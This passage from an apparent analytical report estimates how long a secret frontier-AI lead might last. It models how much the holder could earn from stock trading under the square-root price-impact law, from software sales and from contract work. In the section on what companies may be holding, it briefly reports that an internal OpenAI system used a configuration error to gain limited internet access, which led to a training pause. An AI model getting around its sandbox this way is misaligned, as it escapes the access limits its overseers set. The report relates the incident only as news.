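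If GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's model, the lead lasted three weeks counting from the end of March, or eight counting from the beginning, and less if OpenAI had GPT-5.5 working for a while before release. If it didn't, the lead may have lasted about six months, until GPT-6 Astra topped the index in September. The evidence better supports the view that GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's model, at least in general ability.

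Mythos was fully secret only in the weeks before 7 April, and outsiders could see its effects only later. Epoch AI reported that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record from before Mythos. Those disclosures came from partners who were openly using the model to fix their own software, so the effects would have been harder to see if its holder had kept it for itself.

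### What the companies may be holding now

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they have released (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The report cites more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside the companies. They said many employees doubt that the models can be released safely, and some want to reserve future models for internal use or stop training new ones altogether.

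Unnamed sources can't be checked, and employees who worry about a model may well overstate its power. But some public evidence supports their claims. Mills points to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, long one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which a mathematician at Anthropic produced with an unreleased research version of Claude. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the volunteers who run the proof-checking system Lean and its library said they had formally verified the proof. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. None of this measures the gap in months, and a gap is easier to show in mathematics than in other skills.

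If both companies have much stronger models, the report describes a gap between each company and the public, and neither company need be far ahead of the other. A secret lead, as defined here, requires a gap between competitors, and the report contains no evidence of one. It does suggest that companies may be keeping models internal for longer before release, which would make public rankings a less reliable guide to who is ahead.

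Delays before release haven't become indefinite. Exame noted that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use a week before the Axios report, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said it will stop releasing models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Safety measures can keep a model private for longer, but they can also shorten a lead. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an internal system used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). If rivals kept working, an 11-day pause would use up more than a fifth of a seven-week lead.

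### Whether a lead can lengthen itself

Forethought and Kokotajlo both take seriously the idea that automated research could widen a lead, but the record up to mid-2026 gives it little support. OpenAI's three long periods in the lead lasted 29, 31 and 26 weeks, so they did not get longer overall, and each ended when a rival overtook it. The leading score has also risen at a nearly constant rate since September 2024. But this evidence covers only released models, and the strongest claims about automation concern models that nobody outside the companies can test.

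AI developers now use far more AI in their own work. OpenAI's researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. That figure doesn't show how much faster the research goes. Epoch also looked for an effect on finished work in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It reported in July that contributors added code that took very high effort on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. This is a sign of faster programming, but research also needs large experiments, which have to wait for chips.

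*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, gives the most direct evidence. In it, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released its private measurements of *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. Lower is better. On the logarithmic scale OpenAI uses, GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. The curve falls steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and "only in a smaller part to automation", though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

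He expects this could change suddenly. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before they began solving them one after another. He thinks a similar run of discoveries in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of building a model, is conceivable as soon as 2027. A developer that made those discoveries first and kept them secret would have a lead that helped it get further ahead. This is still only a forecast. He has a good view of the evidence but also an interest in the company's importance, though he makes the forecast while arguing for common limits on development.

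Outside readers disagree about the chart. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to OpenAI's next internal model, which makes him more confident that progress is accelerating. He also points out that the score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was much better. Most of the progress in that period came from later stages of training, which perplexity misses. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text.

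Even a perfect curve for OpenAI would not show how far it leads. Microsoft's AI chief objected that perplexity scores can't be compared directly across companies, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Suppose automation makes the leader 15% faster than a rival without it, and the rival needs four months to reach the leader's present position. In that time the leader does 4.6 months of work, so its lead grows by about 18 days. If the rival's own tools make it 7% faster, the lead grows by about a week. The 15% is an assumption, since OpenAI has not published how much automation contributed. No measurement so far shows one company working one and a half times as fast as its nearest competitor, as the earlier example assumed.

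### Three windows, and which view they help

These measurements are the reason for the three windows in the worked examples.

- The *short window* of seven weeks is the median time a model has led the index since February 2024. It fits a world in which the nearest rival keeps its models private for about as long as the leader does. GPT-5.5 Pro, which Fable 5 overtook after 47 days, is a typical case.
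- The *middle window* of four months allows for a better model or a slower rival. No other company released a model as strong as o1 or GPT-5 for a little over three months, and none matched GPT-5.2 Pro for about four. It is also Epoch's figure for the open-weight lag.
- The *long window* of twelve months corresponds to GPT-4, the only model to lead for so long, and it falls within Graham's range for Mythos. It would take a discovery that rivals neither copy nor make for themselves, or research that really does speed itself up.

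There is far more evidence for the short and middle windows than for the long one. GPT-4 had a year's lead when few companies had tried to build anything like it, and by 2026 several were spending heavily to do so. But the evidence for shorter leads comes almost entirely from released models, and a secret model might keep its advantage somewhat longer. One could reasonably assign most of the probability to the middle window and some to the long one.

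Leads this short count against the view that secret use pays best, because the trading firms Abramovitch has in mind could take most of a year to set up. To profit in time, the holder would need accounts, staff and trading capital already in place. Short leads support Ball's case for selling openly, because a developer with existing customers can start charging for a new model the day it releases it. They also weaken the third view for now, since a lead that closes in seven weeks leaves little time for faster research to compound. The case for that view would quickly become stronger if one company reached Pachocki's run of discoveries first.

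## How much trading could earn

Profit from trading has a ceiling because only a small amount of any asset is for sale at the current price. In a stock market, sellers post offers at a range of prices, and a large buyer takes the lowest offers first, then pays more for the rest. *The "double" square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues, 2025), a study of orders on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, found that even in the most heavily traded shares, the amount on offer at the best price is typically about one ten-thousandth of a day's trading. In a stock that trades $1 billion a day, that comes to $100,000. A trader who wants $20 million of the stock has to buy it in many pieces, and sellers tend to raise their prices after each purchase.

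Trading profit has a ceiling only if each extra dollar costs more to trade than the one before, as *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014) points out. If a broker's commission were the only cost and stayed the same for every dollar, a trader whose edge exceeded it could always double the profit by doubling the stake. Price impact makes each extra dollar more expensive to trade, and it soon becomes the main cost as orders grow. The ceiling therefore depends on how quickly impact rises with order size.

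### The square-root law

Over the past 30 years or so, researchers have found roughly the same relationship in many markets, which they call the square-root law:

Impact = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Here Q is the size of the order and V is the total value of the stock traded in a day. Daily volatility, σ (sigma), is roughly the size of an ordinary day's price movement, and Y is a constant near 1. If a stock usually moves 2% a day, an order for 1% of the day's trading pushes the price by about 0.2%. Under the square-root law, an order four times as large pushes it only twice as far. The example at the start of the report simplified this by having each extra $1 billion add the same impact, which understates the cost of small orders and overstates the cost of large ones.

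The most thorough test is Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*. Most earlier studies relied on private records from particular hedge funds, whose trades might not be typical. Sato and Kanazawa had every order sent to the Tokyo exchange from 2012 to 2019, with codes that let them follow each trader. They treated a run of purchases by the same trader as one large order and measured how far the price moved while the trader carried it out. They estimated the power of Q/V from these data, and the square-root law predicts it should be 0.5.

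Across 2,299 sets of stock data, the average power was 0.489. The same method also gave 0.489 on simulated prices that followed the law exactly, so the small shortfall came from the method. The 1,293 most active traders, measured one by one, had an average power of 0.493.

The law also holds outside Japanese shares. Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact*, estimated a power of 0.48 from about 190,000 orders in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested the law on Apple's shares and found that a square root fit much better than a straight line. This evidence is weaker because it covers one company and Vasaikar had to infer from anonymous records which trades belonged together.

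The constant Y is less certain than the power. Sato and Kanazawa's average is 0.84 when they group orders by stock and 1.5 when they group them by trader. Vasaikar's estimate for Apple is 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. Differences in how researchers measure volatility may explain some of this spread. A Y of 1 is a reasonable round figure.

Maitrier and colleagues concluded that a large order's impact on prices is mostly mechanical, meaning that the market responds to the volume someone buys whatever the reason. They shuffled traders' identities to create imaginary large orders out of unrelated people's trades, and these moved prices just as much as real ones. Economists have often explained impact differently, arguing that other traders raise their prices because they suspect a large buyer knows something. If Maitrier and colleagues are right, the holder of a secret lead would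 lose about as much to price impact as anyone else trading the same volume, at least at first, however good its forecasts were.

*Co-impact* (2018) reports that the law works fairly well for orders between 0.1% and 10% of a day's trading, while the impact of smaller orders is closer to a straight line. *Order flow and price formation* (2021), a review, cites one large study that found a logarithmic formula fitted better than a square root. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) adds that the law holds only if traders carry out the order neither very fast nor very slowly. In the Tokyo data, most large orders were between 0.1% and 1% of the day's trading, and orders of 10% were rare. The law therefore has the least evidence for very large orders, which a trader with an exceptional edge would most want to place.

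### The best size for an order

Suppose a trader expects a stock to rise by an edge *a* beyond its present price. If the whole order pays the impact, the expected profit is:

Profit = Q × (a − Yσ√(Q/V))

The first term in the bracket is the gain on each dollar traded, and the second is the loss to price impact. The example below assumes a trader with a 0.5% edge in a stock that trades $1 billion a day and has a volatility of 2%, with Y at 1.

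| Order | Share of the day's trading | Price impact | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million | 0.25% | 0.10% | $10,000 |
| $10 million | 1% | 0.20% | $30,000 |
| $27.8 million | 2.8% | 0.33% | $46,300 |
| $40 million | 4% | 0.40% | $40,000 |
| $62.5 million | 6.25% | 0.50% | $0 |
| $90 million | 9% | 0.60% | −$90,000 |

The best order stops short of the point where impact equals the edge. An extra dollar pays the current impact itself, and it also makes every other dollar in the order slightly more expensive. Under the square-root law the two effects together cost one and a half times the current impact. The trader should keep buying until that cost equals the edge, which happens when the impact has reached two-thirds of *a*. Solving for the order gives:

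Best order = V × (2a / 3Yσ)²

Best profit = best order × a/3

Hey and colleagues get the same two-thirds from a more detailed model when the forecast comes true some time after trading ends. If the forecast loses its value quickly, the trader should trade faster and accept more impact. In their futures data, impact faded over about a fifth of a day. At that rate, under their formula, a trader whose forecast fades over a whole day should give up 80% of the edge to impact.

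Substituting the first formula into the second gives a maximum profit of 4Va³ / 27Y²σ². Profit grows with the cube of the edge, so doubling the edge makes a trader eight times as much money. This is because the trader earns twice as much on each dollar and can profitably trade four times as many dollars.

Placing too large an order costs much more than placing one that is too small. If the trader in the table believes Y is 2 when it is really 1, the order will be a quarter of the right size and the profit will still be half of the maximum. If the trader believes Y is 0.5, the order will be four times too large, and an expected profit of $46,300 becomes an expected loss of $185,000. Hey and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when traders misjudge how sharply the impact curve bends or how quickly impact fades. Overconfidence in the forecast can also erase the profit. A trader who sizes the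 order for an edge of 0.5% makes nothing if the true edge is 0.33%. A new trading operation would have to learn these numbers from its own trades, which would use up part of the short time before rivals catch up.

### A thousand stocks

Suppose the holder of a secret lead finds an edge of 0.5% in each of 1,000 such stocks on every trading day. It buys the ones it expects to rise and sells short the ones it expects to fall, meaning it sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The most profitable order is 2.8% of each stock's volume, or $27.8 billion in total, and the expected profit is about $46 million a day. There are 35 trading days in seven weeks, 84 in four months and 252 in a year.

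| Edge | Share of volume | Profit per day | Seven weeks | Four months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.7% | $5.8 million | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 0.5% | 2.8% | $46 million | $1.6 billion | $3.9 billion | $11.7 billion |
| 1% | 11% | $370 million | $13.0 billion | $31.1 billion | $93.3 billion |

The assumptions are generous. Few companies have shares that trade $1 billion a day, and if only 300 did, the middle row would fall to $14 million a day. With all thousand stocks, the daily profit would be $21 million if Y were 1.5 and $97 million if Y were Vasaikar's uncorrected 0.69. The bottom row would require the holder to do 11% of all trading in a thousand major stocks every day, which is beyond the range where the square-root law is well supported.

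An edge of 0.5% is a lot to find in a thousand stocks every day. If a stock moves 2% on a typical day and the forecast comes true within that day, a 0.5% edge means being right about the direction roughly 60% of the time. An edge of 1% means being right nearly 70% of the time. If the thousand forecasts were also independent, the holder in the middle row would lose money on only about one day a year. But real forecasts tend to go wrong together, because one piece of news can move hundreds of stocks at once.

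With a two-month start-up delay, an edge of 0.5% would earn nothing in seven weeks, about $1.9 billion in four months and $9.7 billion in twelve.

### What the model leaves out

The formula leaves out the cost of selling the position. It also overstates the cost of buying, because it prices the whole order at the peak impact even though the first pieces cost less. *A Million Metaorder Analysis of Market Impact on the Bitcoin* (2014) finds that a trader pays about two-thirds of the peak impact on average. Correcting only for that would raise the best daily profit in the example to $104 million. But selling pushes the price down just as buying pushed it up. If the impact of buying has faded by the time the trader sells, the round trip costs four-thirds of the peak impact, and the best profit falls to $26 million a day. The yields over the three windows are then $0.9 billion, $2.2 billion and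 $6.6 billion.

The cost of the sale depends on whether impact fades. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) reports that studies disagree. Early studies found that about two-thirds of the peak impact was permanent. If so, the trader would sell at the raised price and recover much of the cost. Studies that followed prices over several days found a clear decline, though a small part of the impact may be permanent. The lower figures are therefore safer.

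The model also assumes that the edge never shrinks. Other firms watch prices closely, and a newcomer that regularly bought before good news would change the patterns they see, even if they never learned who it was. If they adapted enough to reduce the edge by a tenth every month, profit would fall by 27% a month, because it depends on the cube of the edge. The holder in the example would earn $2.6 billion in four months instead of $3.9 billion, and $3.5 billion in twelve months instead of $11.7 billion. The last eight months would add less than $1 billion.

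Starting capital also limits earnings. If each forecast takes five days to come true, the holder has to carry five days' orders at once, worth $139 billion. That is more than the $131 billion Anthropic held when it filed to go public. A holder with $10 billion for trading and another $10 billion in loans could place only $4 billion of new orders a day, or $4 million in each stock, and would earn $15 million a day. That adds up to $0.5 billion in seven weeks, $1.3 billion in four months and $3.8 billion in a year.

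With limited capital, the holder in this case trades a seventh of the most profitable amount but earns about a third of the maximum profit, because the first dollars traded in each stock barely move its price. Doubling the capital would less than double the earnings.

Lenders can also demand more cash as security when a position loses value (a margin call), and a trader who cannot pay has to sell at once. This happened in July 2026 to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. AI-related stocks fell, the fund lost 67% in the month, and Citadel bought most of its stock holdings, according to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss*. A trader forced to sell can lose money even if it is right about where prices will eventually go.

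### What the best trading firms earn

Real firms' results give some idea of whether these sums are possible. Jane Street is a *market maker*, a firm that offers to buy and sell throughout the day and earns the small gap between its two prices. It made a record $39.6 billion in net trading revenue in 2025, more than its biggest rivals, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (2026). By the end of July 2026 it had made more than $40 billion for the year, despite losing roughly $15 billion that month, so it must have made about $55 billion in the first half. Hudson River Trading, another firm that relies heavily on computers, made a record $11.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Eastmoney's *Hudson River Trading第二季度交易收入达到创纪录的114亿美元* (2026).

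The $11.7 billion in the example is about 30% of Jane Street's 2025 revenue, so a newcomer would need to operate at that scale from its first day. With an edge of 1%, it would earn more than twice Jane Street's revenue for that year, which is hard to believe even of a very good forecaster.

These revenues are also an imperfect guide to what forecasting earns. Jane Street's 2025 total includes gains on long-term investments, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Lost $15 Billion in Its First Down Month*. The firm was an early investor in Anthropic and in CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity. Much of the rest of its revenue comes from market making, which depends on handling thousands of trades within milliseconds, so a model that takes several seconds to analyze a company's accounts cannot compete for it. In the first quarter of 2026, Jane Street kept only $10.3 billion of its $16.1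 billion in revenue as profit.

Supporters of secret trading estimate the whole industry's net trading revenue at about $200 billion a year. Figures from individual firms make this plausible but do not confirm it. Jane Street's 2025 revenue would be a fifth of that total. If Jane Street kept up its pace from the first seven months of 2026, and Hudson River Trading matched its record quarter all year, the two would make about $115 billion. So $200 billion could be too low for 2026, an exceptional year. For an ordinary year it could be too high, depending on whether one counts banks' trading desks. A better forecaster could not capture all of this revenue, because it includes investment gains and payment for services the forecaster would not provide. The $11.7 billion in the example would be about 6% of the total.

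Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund is a closer comparison, because it makes money by using computers to predict prices. Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), gives the fund's average return from 1988 to 2018 as 66% a year before fees and 39% after them. Yet Renaissance limited the fund to about $10 billion and paid out profits instead of reinvesting them, presumably because its managers expected extra money to earn much less.

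A 66% return on $10 billion is $6.6 billion a year, or $2.2 billion in four months. These happen to match the example's yields after the cost of selling. Medallion took many years and a large research staff to reach that level, and the holder of a secret lead would have to do it almost immediately. The holder might have a better forecasting system than Renaissance did, but its competitors would have improved too.

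### Fast growth from a small start

Theo Summer, a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Kalshi is an American prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a change in interest rates. The article does not report how much of the gain was luck or how many people tried the same thing and lost, and winners are far more likely than losers to appear in the news.

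Taken at face value, the money grew about 54,000-fold, doubling roughly every two weeks. At the same rate, the next seven months would have turned $1.9 million into $103 billion. Such growth isn't possible on a prediction market, because the trader soon wants to buy more contracts than other people are willing to sell at a good price. Only a few mispriced contracts are large enough for a trader with $1.9 million, while almost any is large enough for one with $35.

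The holder in the thousand-stock example earns $1.9 million in about 16 minutes of trading, although its percentage return on each position is tiny. Summer's growth rate is useful evidence about the edge because it shows that AI tools may find badly priced contracts, but it provides very little evidence about capacity.

The same story suggests this edge will not stay private for long. Two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition open to people and machines. Summer's co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon, and said hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy forecasting tools. A secret system would have to beat these publicly available ones as well as human traders, because an edge is worth less to each trader when others share it.

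### Bets on currencies, bonds and whole markets

Trading volume is far larger in the major currencies, government bonds and stock-index futures than in the shares of a single company, so a trader can place larger orders there with the same effect on the price. Hey and colleagues' futures data suggest that the square-root law applies in at least some of these markets. But there are only a few dozen large markets of this kind, and the forecasts that matter in them often take weeks to come true.

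Suppose a market trades $500 billion a day and moves 0.5% on a typical day, and the holder expects it to rise by 1% over the next month. Forecasts that strong would get the direction right two times in three, which would be remarkable. The formula for the most profitable order gives $889 billion, nearly two days of trading. No company could finance that, and it is far outside the range in which anyone has tested the law. A $50 billion order, equal to 10% of one day's trading, would move the price by 0.16% and earn an expected $420 million net of that impact.

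The market typically moves about 2.3% up or down over a month, which is $1.1 billion on the holder's position. The holder would lose money on more than a third of monthly bets. With one bet a month, the expected profit would be $1.7 billion over four months, with nearly a one in four chance of an overall loss. Over a year it would be about $5 billion, with a one in ten chance of a loss. In the short window the holder has time for only one or two bets, so luck would matter more than skill. Luck matters less for a trader who makes 1,000 small bets a day, because errors in different stocks partly cancel out.

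The holder could bet on several markets at once, but this helps only if the markets move separately. Currencies, bonds and share indexes often react to the same news, such as a change in interest rates, so ten positions may amount to two or three independent bets.

Jane Street's July loss shows that even an experienced firm's months of good results can come from fewer separate successes than they seem to. Part of the loss came from its stake in Situational Awareness and part from bets that Asian shares outside the AI industry would rise. In an internal memo, the firm said it had lost largely on the same group of trades that had done very well in the second quarter, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！*.

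Large directional bets could therefore earn more than the thousand-stock example in a lucky year, but they are a poor basis for an estimate. A holder that borrowed money to make these bets larger could lose everything before rivals caught up.

### Whether the system could trade at all

All these sums depend on a forecasting skill that public models have not shown. In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1, eight leading models traded US technology stocks in four competitions, and only six of the 32 results were profitable, according to ThinkAdvisor. Researchers at Tsinghua University had ten models trade Chinese shares, with the companies' names hidden so the models could not rely on remembered history. Klement reports that, after the researchers removed gains from general market trends, the best model had earned 0.2% from choosing stocks over the entire test and the other nine had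 lost money. By comparison, the thousand-stock example needs an edge of 0.5% on every trade. These were simple tests of models without a trading firm's data, and a secret system might be much better, so they show only how large the improvement would have to be.

If the holder has that skill and its accounts and capital are ready, a four-month lead might earn between $1 billion and $4 billion, which supports part of Mollick's argument. That would be a huge profit for a small group but a modest sum for a developer that already spends billions on chips every quarter. Trading on this scale would also leave most of a large developer's chips free, which supports the view that a lead is worth more when used for research.

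## How much software sales and contract work could earn

Income from software sales and contract work depends mainly on how quickly customers decide to buy and then pay, whereas a trader can use a forecast as soon as the market opens.

### The fastest sales growth on record

Anthropic's growth has no precedent in business software, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026), so its sales give a rough upper limit on how fast a software business can grow. Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion at the end of that year and $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to the investment firm InterCapital. It reached about $81 billion by the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

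The money the company actually charged customers was much less.

| Quarter | Revenue | Revenue × 4 | Run rate reported around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | $2.0 billion | $8.2 billion | $9 billion, end of December |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $18.9 billion | $30 billion, early in the next quarter |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46.2 billion | $47 billion, late May |
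| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $67.8 billion | above $65 billion, end of July |

The 2026 revenue figures come from Anthropic's amended share-sale filing, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), and from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). The first row is the $4.59 billion that Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives for all of 2025, minus revenue from the first nine months. The run rate rose ninefold that year, but revenue was only half of the year-end run rate.

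Even these sums may overstate the company's revenue relative to its competitors'. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that Anthropic reports its revenue gross, which makes its figures larger than those of companies that report net. This means that when Anthropic sells through a partner, it counts the customer's whole payment, including the part the partner keeps.

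Growth has also begun to slow. Revenue rose 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third. The filing warns that growth could slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

### From growth to money received

Suppose a new product's run rate rises by the same amount every month from its first day on sale. Over any period, the average run rate is half the final one. Since run rate is a yearly figure, the revenue is:

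Revenue in the window = monthly rise in run rate × months² ÷ 24

If a product's annualized revenue starts at zero and rises by $90 million a month, it reaches $360 million after four months. It averages $180 million over that time, so the seller takes in $60 million. At the same rate of growth, an eight-month window would bring in four times as much, or $240 million.

Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $81 billion in the first ten months of 2026, an average increase of $7.2 billion a month. At that rate, the formula predicts $24.3 billion more revenue in the first nine months than a steady $9 billion a year would have brought in. The actual figure was $26.5 billion, so straight-line growth is a fair approximation.

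Start-ups are a closer comparison for a holder that sells under a new name. Lovable, a Swedish company whose product builds websites and apps from written descriptions, said in July 2025 that it had reached a run rate of $100 million eight months after its launch. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, took about two years from its 2023 release to reach $100 million, around the start of 2025. In November 2025, it announced that it had passed $1 billion. Anthropic grew from $87 million to $1 billion during 2024.

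The record for getting from nothing to $100 million is about eight months, and the next tenfold rise took both companies ten or eleven months. The table shows how much each pace would bring in, counting only revenue above the starting level.

| Pace | Monthly rise in run rate | Seven weeks | Four months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable, first eight months | $12.5 million | $1 million | $8 million | $75 million |
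| Cursor, 2025 | $90 million | $10 million | $60 million | $540 million |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $670 million | $70 million | $440 million | $4 billion |
| Anthropic, January to October 2026 | $7.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $4.8 billion | $43 billion |

The third row slightly overstates Anthropic's extra revenue because the company's growth sped up during 2025. The formula gives $4 billion for the year, but Anthropic's accounts show $3.6 billion.

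A newcomer could not match the bottom row. Anthropic's customers as a group now spend about nine times what they did a year ago. If that ratio applies to the third quarter, customers Anthropic already had in the summer of 2025 accounted for about $12.4 billion of the $17 billion. These customers already had contracts and employees who used the product every day, so they could spend more without choosing a new supplier.

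Anthropic's five biggest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each, according to the data company Sacra. More than half of the Fortune 500 paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). These customers were mostly paying to use Anthropic's models, and a holder that keeps its best model to itself cannot sell them access to it.

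A secret system might write dozens of products at once, which no start-up can do. Ten products that each grew as fast as Cursor would together outpace Anthropic's growth in 2025. But Cursor is a rare success among thousands of software companies, and most new products find few buyers even when they work well. Writing the software would no longer be the hard part, but the system's owner would still need people to sell each product and answer customers' questions.

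### What slows a seller who hides the capability

An AI developer usually draws attention to its products by announcing a new model and publishing its test scores. A developer keeping its lead secret can't do that, and its advertisements have to compete with dozens of others for customers.

A strong model also needs a good product around it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) compares two models from late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the paper's tests, but Opus 4.5 gave users a better experience because Anthropic had spent longer improving Claude Code, the program through which the model works on a user's files. A lead holder that had put all its effort into the model would have to improve its product during the lead, with few customers to learn from.

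Large companies then check a supplier before they give its software access to their data. They send long questionnaires and often ask for an independent audit called a SOC 2 report. The more demanding type covers how well the supplier's security worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. A company set up to sell the secret system's software could not have this type of report after seven weeks and would be unlikely to have one after four months. An established developer can sell under its own name and rely on its existing audits, although its auditors may still have to examine the new product.

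The reviewers may also ask which AI models handle the customer's data. A false answer would be fraud, and refusing to answer might lose the sale.

Customers commonly take 30 days or more to pay an invoice. Subscriptions can bring cash in sooner if customers pay for a year in advance. If a customer pays $120,000 for a year's subscription at the start of the fourth month, the seller has all of that cash by the end of the month, although only $10,000 of it counts as revenue by then. But buyers are less likely to pay a year ahead to a supplier they have never used.

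Selling software would reveal something about the company's AI. Cloutier and colleagues describe a repeated pattern in which one developer releases a strong model, and others work out the key advances and reproduce them. "Nothing stays secret forever", they write, especially with distillation. A finished program reveals much less than a model does, since rivals can't distil it, but it would still show what is possible. If a small company released fifty excellent programs in a month, competitors would guess how it had done so, and some would try harder to catch up. Selling more software would therefore make the lead harder to keep secret.

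These delays also reduce later revenue, because each month's growth builds on the months before it. The next table applies the delays to Anthropic's 2026 pace.

| Assumption | Seven weeks | Four months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales start on the first day and customers pay at once | $0.8 billion | $4.8 billion | $43 billion |
| Two months to build the product and pass reviews | $0 | $1.2 billion | $30 billion |
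| The same, and customers pay a month late | $0 | $0.3 billion | $24 billion |

In the middle window of four months, three months of delay remove about 94% of the money. A hidden seller would also grow more slowly than this. With the same delays, growing at Cursor's pace would bring in about $4 million in four months and $300 million in twelve. Anthropic's 2025 pace would bring in $28 million in four months and $2.3 billion in twelve. Someone selling software in secret should therefore expect nothing from a short lead and tens of millions of dollars at best from a middle one. A twelve-month lead might bring in between a few hundred million dollars and about $2 billion.

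Sales don't stop when a rival catches up, so a software business could be worth much more than it had earned by then. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but their own firm still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. A holder whose customers were as attached to its products would keep earning after the lead ended, though that income would come too late to spend during the lead.

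### How large the market for contract work is

Freelance websites are the easiest place for a newcomer to find contract work. On Upwork, one of the largest, clients spent about $4 billion in 2024, according to the company's annual report. A supplier that won a tenth of that would take in $400 million a year.

Companies that run other firms' computer systems or advise those firms earn far more. Accenture reported revenue of $69.7 billion for the year to August 2025, split almost evenly between consulting and long-term work it manages for clients. The latest annual revenue from around the same time was about $30 billion at Tata Consultancy Services, $20 billion at Cognizant and $19 billion at Infosys. Together the four companies took in almost $140 billion.

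Accenture, which has more than 700,000 employees and works for most of the world's largest companies, added just under $5 billion to its annual revenue in that year. It would be extraordinary for a new supplier with no customer references to win 1% of the four firms' combined revenue in its first year. That share would be about $1.4 billion, or nearly 30% of what Accenture added.

Demand for cheap contract work is shrinking. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, tracked 49,610 freelancers across about 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work that language models do best.

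In those categories, a freelancer's profile, education, work history and client ratings also became about 7.8% less predictive, combined, of who got hired, while the hourly rate a freelancer asked for became a better predictor. An unknown supplier therefore has a better chance than before, but has to charge little.

Small freelance jobs have suffered most. Upwork said AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese report on freelance platforms. The report also cites the data firm Vollna, which found declines in 11 of 12 main categories, including 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking and 20% in translation. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the market as a whole. Many clients who would have posted small jobs now use a chatbot instead, and a secret system could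 win them back only by doing something the public chatbot can't.

Harder work is holding up better. Upwork (2026) reports from its own survey and platform data that new contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%, so total spending on them grew by about 65%. Projects in which experts use AI within an established profession grew by 72%, and earnings from them rose by 22%. Upwork benefits financially when its market looks healthy, but OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, also found larger budgets for AI-related projects. A holder would do best with these larger jobs, but clients ask for experience on them. Huxiu reports that nearly half of the AI-related IT projects call for an expert.

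### How much of the work AI agents can finish

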